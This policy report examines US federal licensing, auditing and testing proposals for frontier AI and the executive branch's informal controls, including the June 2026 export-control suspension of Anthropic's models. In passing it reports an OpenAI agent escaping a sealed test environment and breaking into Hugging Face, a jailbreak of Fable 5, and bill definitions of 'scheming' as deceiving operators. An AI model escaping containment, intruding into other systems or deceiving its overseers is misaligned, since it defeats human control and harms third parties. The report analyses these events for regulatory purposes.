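# Federal Licensing and Mandatory Auditing Proposals for Advanced AI in the United States

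## What do licensing and mandatory auditing mean for AI?

As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute in the United States required the developer of a frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest level of capability) to hold a license or undergo an audit, though several bills in Congress would change that. A license is government permission that a developer must have before it can train, deploy or release a model, or before it can operate at all. An audit is an outside party's check of whether the developer's safety claims and practices meet a stated standard. A mandatory audit requires the developer to undergo this check but not to get permission to proceed.

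*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models and let the Commerce Secretary block them, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors. Lawmakers had not settled which core ideas should go into a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In June, without any such law, the executive branch forced Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

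### The harms in view

The bills target rare but very large harms from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Biased hiring software and copyright disputes fall outside that definition. CNA reported that Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill with the same figures. Smaller versions of two of these harms, a cyberattack and loss of control, already occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI software (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

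### Eight tools, from disclosure to a ban

Congress has a range of tools for these harms, and their names don't reliably show how strict each one is. To compare them, it helps to ask who has to act first, who bears the burden of proof (and so loses when the evidence is unclear), and what happens if the government does nothing, whether from caution or lack of staff. The table gives the usual answers, from the weakest tool to the strongest, though a single clause in a bill can change any of them.

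| Tool | Who acts first | Who bears the burden of proof | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes a report | The government, if it claims the report is missing or false | The model goes out |
| Registration | The developer files its details | The developer, but only to show that it has filed | The developer carries on |
| Incident reporting | The developer reports after something goes wrong | The government, if it claims the developer kept quiet | The model keeps running |
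| Audit | The developer hires an auditor and opens its records | The developer before the auditor; the government before a court | The model stays in use |
| Government testing | The developer hands over the model | The government, unless the law sets a pass mark | The model goes out, unless the law demands a finished test |
| License before release | The developer applies | The developer | The model stays unreleased |
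| License to operate | The company applies before it starts work | The company | The company cannot start |
| Ban | Congress forbids a class of systems | The government, to show that a system belongs to the class | The ban stands but nobody enforces it |

**Disclosure** leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer would have to post a report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer could redact trade secrets if it gave a reason. No official would have to approve the report first, so this requirement alone would not stop a company from publishing an alarming test result and releasing the model the same day.

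**Registration** can be much weaker than its wording suggests. The same bill says a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file. That sounds like a license, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause gives the official who receives it no safety grounds for rejecting it. A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, while breaches of the bill's disclosure, reporting and audit duties could cost up to $1 million a day.

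Under the **incident reporting** requirement, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it reasonably believed one had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control over a model and theft of its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. If lives were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which Lau and colleagues list among the July bills, would instead set up a voluntary reporting system, along with a framework for testing models before deployment.

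How demanding an audit is depends on the standard it applies, and the July FRONTIER text contains two. Every large developer would pay for a yearly check of whether it had followed its own safety framework, the written plan that explains how it finds and limits catastrophic risks. A company with a weak plan could pass that check, as long as the plan met any minimum the regulator set. The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organization, a private body authorized by the government, to judge whether their plan and practices are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

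Government inaction could delay the tougher of those two audits but not the yearly check. The bill itself sets the yearly check to begin one year after enactment for companies already large enough. The tougher assessment would begin no earlier than a year after the regulator first licensed an auditor with capacity to take a client. The regulator could therefore postpone that duty indefinitely, without anyone breaking the law, by never licensing such an auditor.

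With **government testing**, public employees examine the model or direct the examination, instead of relying on a firm that the developer pays. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would require developers to hand over whatever the testing program requested, including code, training data and model weights. Developers could not deploy a covered system without complying, and fines would start at $1 million for each day of violation. By this account, developers would only have to take part, so a model could do badly and still go on sale. The bill also includes a plan to use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to a copy of the text at Congress.wiki. The SAFE AI Act would add government-set safety standards and a power to block models.

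A **license before release** bars a developer from releasing a model until the regulator approves it. A **license to operate** attaches to the company, so losing it could end research and internal use as well as sales. The July FRONTIER text includes a license to operate for auditors but requires no license for developers. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and the regulator would have to find every element of its plan adequate. The regulator would have to revoke the license if technology later made the auditor's methods obsolete. News reports about "licensing" under that version of the bill refer to this auditor license.

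A **ban** shifts the argument from whether a particular system is safe to whether it meets the law's definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw "superintelligence" permanently. Their summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems able to dominate humans. A developer would have reason to argue that its newest model fell just short of that definition, and the government would need a way to measure whether it did.

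### One invented model under three regimes

Suppose a fictional company called Calder finishes a model in March. Its engineers have used early versions internally since January. Tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons are inconclusive. Two outside biologists think it would save a skilled attacker months of work, while a third thinks it adds nothing to the published literature.

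Under an audit regime modeled on the July FRONTIER text, Calder releases the model in April and publishes its assessments. The auditor arrives in October, after the public has used the model for six months, and finds in the internal records that Calder's own plan called for a second round of tests whenever experts disagreed. Calder had skipped it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and the government can sue for a fine, but the report does not remove the model from public use. If Calder were large enough to need a licensed auditor, and that auditor judged the danger imminent, the auditor would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill.

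That referral leads to a different instrument, the stop order, which is a government or court order to halt, slow, withhold or shut down a model. Congress could attach this power to any of the weaker tools. In this case too, Calder releases the model in April, and a Commerce Department official reads the biologists' comments in May. The July bill would let the Secretary suspend the model if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, where Calder's lawyers would call the third biologist. If the Secretary waited for better evidence, the model would stay on sale. Anthropic's draft would set a higher bar, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model,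 as CNA reported.

Under a license regime, Calder applies in March and cannot sell access to its model until the agency approves it. The same split among the biologists now counts against the company. Calder can pay for more tests or put tighter limits on what the model will answer, but it must still wait until the agency is satisfied, even if the agency is merely busy. If the third biologist is right, customers go without a safe product for months because two experts were mistaken and the agency was short of staff. Under the audit and stop-order regimes, the corresponding error is leaving a dangerous model in public use while officials assemble their case. Much of the dispute over licensing is about which of these errors is worse and how often each would occur.

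Drafters can make a licensing requirement less strict by letting a company proceed if the regulator doesn't act in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of possible legislation on 30 November. It included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A waiting period ends on its own, so inaction by officials amounts to approval, whereas under a true license the company can't proceed until officials approve.

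Calder's engineers have had the model since January. A license that applies only to release would not cover the months before it, and those months are not clearly safer. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was using an unreleased prototype, among other models. The July FRONTIER text would allow a stop order to apply to internal use. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release, according to Hashim and colleagues.

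### Who would hold these powers

All three leading bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The department already includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not regulate. NIST in turn includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Developers work with CAISI by agreement to test models before release, as OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes. A House draft from June would have given CAISI a basis in statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

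### From framework to law

The proposals stand at different stages, and press coverage often calls all of them bills. The loosest form is a legislative framework, a list of aims with no legal wording. The White House issued one in March 2026 that asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs from surging, among other things. (A developer's safety framework is an unrelated document that happens to share the name.)

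An outline is more specific but leaves the binding language for later. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released one for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer explained that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Nobody can check how a definition or deadline would work until its wording is final.

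A discussion draft is proposed bill text that sponsors circulate for comment before filing, so they can still rewrite or drop any part of it. The SAFE AI Act reached this stage in early December. An earlier draft changed substantially after its release. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June, then broke it up because as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Saxena (2026) traces what became of the pieces in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act.

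A member of Congress introduces a bill by filing it. The bill then receives a number and goes to a committee, but it has no legal force at this stage. The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 in July and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Schiff announced on 3 December that he had introduced the MONITOR Act, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce it, and none has done so.

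A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. Most duties would start some time after enactment. The July FRONTIER text gives the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

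## What did Congress consider between 2023 and 2025, and why did none of it pass?

Between 2023 and 2025, senators proposed licensing the developers of advanced AI, then giving an official the power to block dangerous models, and then making developers submit their models for testing. None of these plans reached a vote in the full Senate or House. Over time, the main proposals would have required less and less of developers before they could release a model.

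### The call for a licensing agency

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, after Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms. According to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman said the agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. A model would also have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Outside experts would then audit whether it met the stated safety thresholds.

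Altman wanted the license to cover future models, not those that existed then. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the country would need it as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to set the threshold, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, though officials would have to adjust the figure as methods became more efficient. He preferred to require a license for any model with specified dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. That approach would track the danger more closely, but a developer would have to test its model before it knew whether the law applied.

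The other two witnesses had reservations. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in elections, and to rely on existing agencies. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a license. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, favored a safety review like the one for new drugs, but he warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules burden small companies so heavily that only big ones can comply. Altman, who ran one of the big companies, had asked senators to exempt startups and open-source projects. That would address part of Marcus's concern, but a startup that grew into a serious rival would eventually lose that exemption and face the full burden.

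The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, took up the idea in September 2023. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* called for an independent body that would license developers and could audit any company that sought a license (AGORA, 2023). To qualify, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

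This plan was much broader than Altman's. It covered "sophisticated general-purpose" models, giving GPT-4, already on sale, as an example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It also included proposals on lawsuits, export controls, deepfakes and children. The senators did not define "sophisticated" or say whether the new body could refuse a license to a company that ran every required program but had built a dangerous model. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would need to define the key elements before it could license firms. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023), but he and Hawley never turned the licensing plan into a bill.

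### Could a regulator know what to require?

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the main scholarly case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can emerge in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is deployed, and that copies can spread quickly after a leak or an open release. They therefore wanted safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building. According to a summary reposted by OwnYourAI (2023), they thought voluntary certification was unlikely to be enough. Government could empower a supervisor to punish violations, or it could require licenses for deployment and perhaps development. They also warned about overregulation.

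Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues were more doubtful in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that proposals often didn't fit the harm they were supposed to prevent. Some goals also conflict. For example, publishing more about how a model works helps outside researchers but can also help attackers. They also saw no technical consensus on the standards and metrics a regulator would apply, and no clear path to one.

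The two papers differ less on the dangers than on how much a regulator must know before it starts. Anderljung and colleagues would begin with duties that don't require a precise safety threshold, such as a risk assessment and outside scrutiny before deployment, and refine the standards later. That works reasonably well for auditing a developer's procedures but less well for licensing, because an official has to grant or refuse a license, and without an agreed measure of acceptable risk the decision depends heavily on that official's judgment. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was especially open to this criticism because a single body would have had to weigh civil rights, national security and consumer protection together.

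Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar avoided much of the problem by asking for less. Under their Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, introduced in November 2023, the Commerce Department would set testing standards for the AI systems with the most serious consequences. Companies would self-certify their compliance, without needing an official's approval first. The weakness is that companies would be vouching for systems they sell, so an official would usually have to catch a false certificate after the fact.

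### From a license to a veto

In April 2024, four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024), which kept the license but covered fewer harms. It dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and only with future models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would notify the regulator before training began and obtain a license before release. The license would come in tiers, so a regulator with doubts about a model could allow a limited release. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

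The senators did not settle who would run the system. Their options included the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. They also left out the risk of people losing control of an AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, objected in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that a highly capable autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well.

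A week before the four senators published their framework, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, offered Congress a more fully drafted proposal, its *Model Legislation* (2024). The draft combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and required permits only for the more dangerous ones. Neil Chilson criticized the emergency powers in *Reason* magazine, writing that they would last six months. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, replied that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. According to the group's list of model legislation, its 2025 successor bill centered on testing requirements.

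Romney's group, now with Senator Maggie Hassan, introduced its own bill on 19 December 2024. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) replaced the license with a government power to block deployment. A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer would run the evaluation itself and submit the results with a notice that it wanted to deploy. The head of the office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the safeguards were insufficient.

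The April framework would have barred the release of a model without a license. Under the December bill, a developer would have needed no further permission if the office never opened a review. The bill also did not expressly bar release during a review, although the Commerce Secretary could have addressed that in regulations on timing. The office could prohibit a model only if it notified the company within five days of finishing the review, so a late decision would have favored the developer.

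Anyone who knowingly deployed a model the office had prohibited faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary, who had 90 days to decide. The bill authorized $50 million for the office. It also barred the office from requiring evaluations for any risk outside the five, so MIRI's objection still applied. The office could study loss of control and report on it to Congress, but it could not make a developer test for it.

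### The testing bill of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), on 29 September 2025. It made loss of control a main concern and dropped the licensing requirement from their earlier proposal. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Every developer of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations would have to take part but would not have to pass, although Nextgov's headline called this a "federal approval framework".

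The program would test how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covered loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning deception of the system's designers or operators. It also included serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Hawley wanted that breadth, arguing that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI", according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). But experts in jailbreaking a model are poorly placed to measure its effect on wages. The definition of loss of control was also loose. It included any behavior contrary to a system's instructions or programming, which could describe an ordinary software bug.

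As part of the testing, expert red teams with skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors would try to make a system misbehave. Outside assessors would take part where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found, but the bill would not require it to fix them. The bill also set no deadline for completing a test, so a developer that cooperated could release its model before the results came back.

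Under the bill, a company became a covered developer, with a duty to cooperate, once it took steps to start a qualifying training run. The bill defined "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company, so a developer that used a model only internally would not breach the ban on deployment, but it would still have to join the program and supply the model's weights on request. The bill set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which had been the maximum in the December 2024 bill, and included no upper limit or appeal procedure.

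The ban on deployment could have been in force when there was no program to join. It had no start date of its own, so it would have applied from enactment, possibly before the program existed. The program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the sunset clause did not mention the ban.

The bill included licensing only as a possible later recommendation. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding that the permanent system would need. Separately, the program would prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". Congress would not have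 to act on the plan or these options. The Secretary could not expand the program to more systems alone, because a new definition of the covered systems would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

Under the bill, Congress would collect evidence before choosing a standard, which partly answers the doubts of Guha and colleagues, but models would not have to meet any standard for years. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill supplied no new funding, and argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was already a "de facto regulatory scheme", certain to grow into active regulation. The fines were large enough to justify that description. That it would grow into active regulation is a prediction, although the plan the bill required does support it.

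### Why the proposals stopped

It is easier to establish where each proposal stopped than why. The two Senate frameworks contained no legislative text that Congress could pass. The Center for AI Policy's draft had no congressional sponsor to introduce it when it came out in April 2024, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Romney's group filed its bill 15 days before that Congress ended, just as Romney was retiring. The American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker entry, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after the introduction. The late filing is enough to explain why that bill did not pass, but not why its sponsors took eight months to turn their framework into a bill.

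Senate leaders also chose not to write a comprehensive bill themselves. Romney and his colleagues had addressed their framework to the Senate's AI working group, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the group left most of the drafting to committees.

The 2025 bill had more time, but it didn't advance. It was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and in mid-2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the bill's latest action. The change of administration is one plausible reason it stalled. FedScoop contrasted the bill with President Trump's turn away from his predecessor's safety-centered approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government worried that overregulation would chill AI development.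 Neither source shows that the change held the bill in committee. It also can't explain the earlier failures, because those proposals stalled under President Biden and a Democratic Senate.

Another common explanation, that the industry changed its mind, does not fit the timing. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 had already stalled by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier call for licensing and audits. Companies may have lobbied against the proposals in private while supporting regulation in public, but Altman's change of position is not evidence of that.

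The Thune-Klobuchar bill, the least strict of the group, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 but never received a floor vote, so strictness alone does not explain why these bills failed. Most bills in Congress die without a floor vote, including many that nobody strongly opposes. These failures are therefore weak evidence that lawmakers considered licensing and rejected it.

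## What does the executive branch already ask of developers without a statute?

The Trump administration has used a voluntary program for reviewing new models, a signed accord on audits and, for 18 days in June 2026, export controls. Only the export controls legally bound a company.

### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The same departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers.

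A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations that officials help select for early access. The period ends when these partners get the model, not at public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer. The order does not make release depend on what officials find.

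Coverage depends on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although biological weapons are among the main dangers the bills in Congress address.

Officials had considered something stricter. Some had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory. By May the draft made review voluntary, with up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off signing that version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

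Under section 3(c) of the signed order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a license. Another provision preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The administration finished the framework by early August but has not published it. Companies don't have to disclose the results of a review or whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The refusal came despite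 a September agreement between the two sides.

The little that is known about the framework's contents comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework exempts open-source models and limits how a developer's own employees can use a model during the 30-day review. The limit on employees would matter if accurate, because the published order does not mention internal use. But the account is secondhand, and outsiders cannot check the document.

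### The accord and its audit deadline

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump posted on Truth Social. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company committed to four layers of control:

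- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". This is closer to the yearly check in the July FRONTIER text than to the tougher assessment in the same text. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Companies do not have to publish the results and face no penalty for breaking their commitments, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties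 Attached*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this commitment could be the most important part of the accord if it lets rivals discuss slowing development without breaching antitrust law. Amodei had said such talks would need a narrow government waiver. A lawsuit already accuses four of the companies of colluding to slow the improvement of their products, and the accord is a weak defense because it has no legal force.

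Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The announcement did not specify the group's authority, and nothing released by the following day gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* A week later Kupor said the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The idea was under consideration, and the accord includes no such government check.

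After the task force met the signatories on 3 December, Hashim and colleagues reported that it had "set" a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The White House statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), describes a softer arrangement in which the companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and form an internal team by that date. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadline therefore depends on the consent of six companies and does not apply to frontier developers that never signed.

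### What happens to a company that refuses

The published text of the June order sets no fine or ban on release for a developer that declines a review. A company that stays out of the accord also faces neither penalty. But the government has other ways to pressure developers, and it has used two of them on Anthropic.

Before the June order, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which barred defense contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. The dispute showed how much business a company could lose by falling out with the administration, although the label was not a penalty for refusing a safety review.

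The second case began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) recount in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, but he refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

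The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately. According to Just Security, the department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

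The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two authorities the letter cited. One was a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The regulation was a poor fit because the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use.

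It was also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. As Rozenshtein notes, it could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as those that help build tools for cyberattacks. That argument is plausible for particular answers but less so as grounds for banning all foreign use. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law went that far.

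The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic countered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. If so, cooperating with government testers did not prevent the shutdown.

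Officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, a guarantee security experts thought might be impossible. They later settled for less. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, it lifted the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company failed to meet its commitments.

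OpenAI was more accommodating. In late June, the White House asked it to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI had not planned to restrict them, but it gave them only to a small group of US organizations that the White House had vetted. Lau and colleagues mention no legal order behind the request. In a leaked memo, Altman wrote that this was not the company's "preferred" way to release a model.

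### Is this already release approval?

Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that the MONITOR Act's licensing requirement would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for that view, because officials decided who could have the model before its public release. In June, Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, described government "approval requirements" that "change constantly and are always a secret".

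The Fable case fits the description less well. Anthropic had already released the model without needing a license, to hundreds of millions of people by its own count, and the government intervened afterward, as it would with a stop order. After the letter arrived, though, Anthropic was in much the same position as a license applicant, because its models stayed off the market until it satisfied the Commerce Department.

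Both cases date from June, before the framework was final. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its later Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but that doesn't show that the company needed permission to release it. Other cases may have stayed secret, since neither side has to disclose a review. On the public evidence, the administration can sometimes block or narrow a release, but it does not require every covered model to wait for approval. Developers may still find it hard to treat review requests as optional after the June cases.

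### What a statute would add

A statute would most clearly add enforceability. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the voluntary access in the June order mandatory. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to review a covered model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

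Export controls are already enforceable, but they target foreign access rather than danger itself. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied with the June letter and still sold Fable to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it. Its American employees could also have kept using the model internally. A safety statute could cover both domestic sales and internal use.

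A statute could also provide due process if its drafters include requirements for written reasons, a hearing, a time limit and an appeal. The letter Anthropic received gave no specifics about the security concern, and Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The June order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

The current approach also doesn't ensure that developers are treated equally. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which made it harder to rule out that officials were punishing a company they disliked. The review framework's secrecy adds to the problem. A coalition that included both Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity complained that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller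 and open-source developers at a disadvantage (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A statute would at least give every developer the same published definition, though officials would still choose which violations to pursue.

Finally, a statute would be more likely to survive a change of president. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, and a later president could revoke the June order just as easily. The accord lasts only as long as its signatories choose to honor it. Repealing a statute takes an act of Congress, although a president who disliked the law could understaff its regulator or decline to use the powers it grants.

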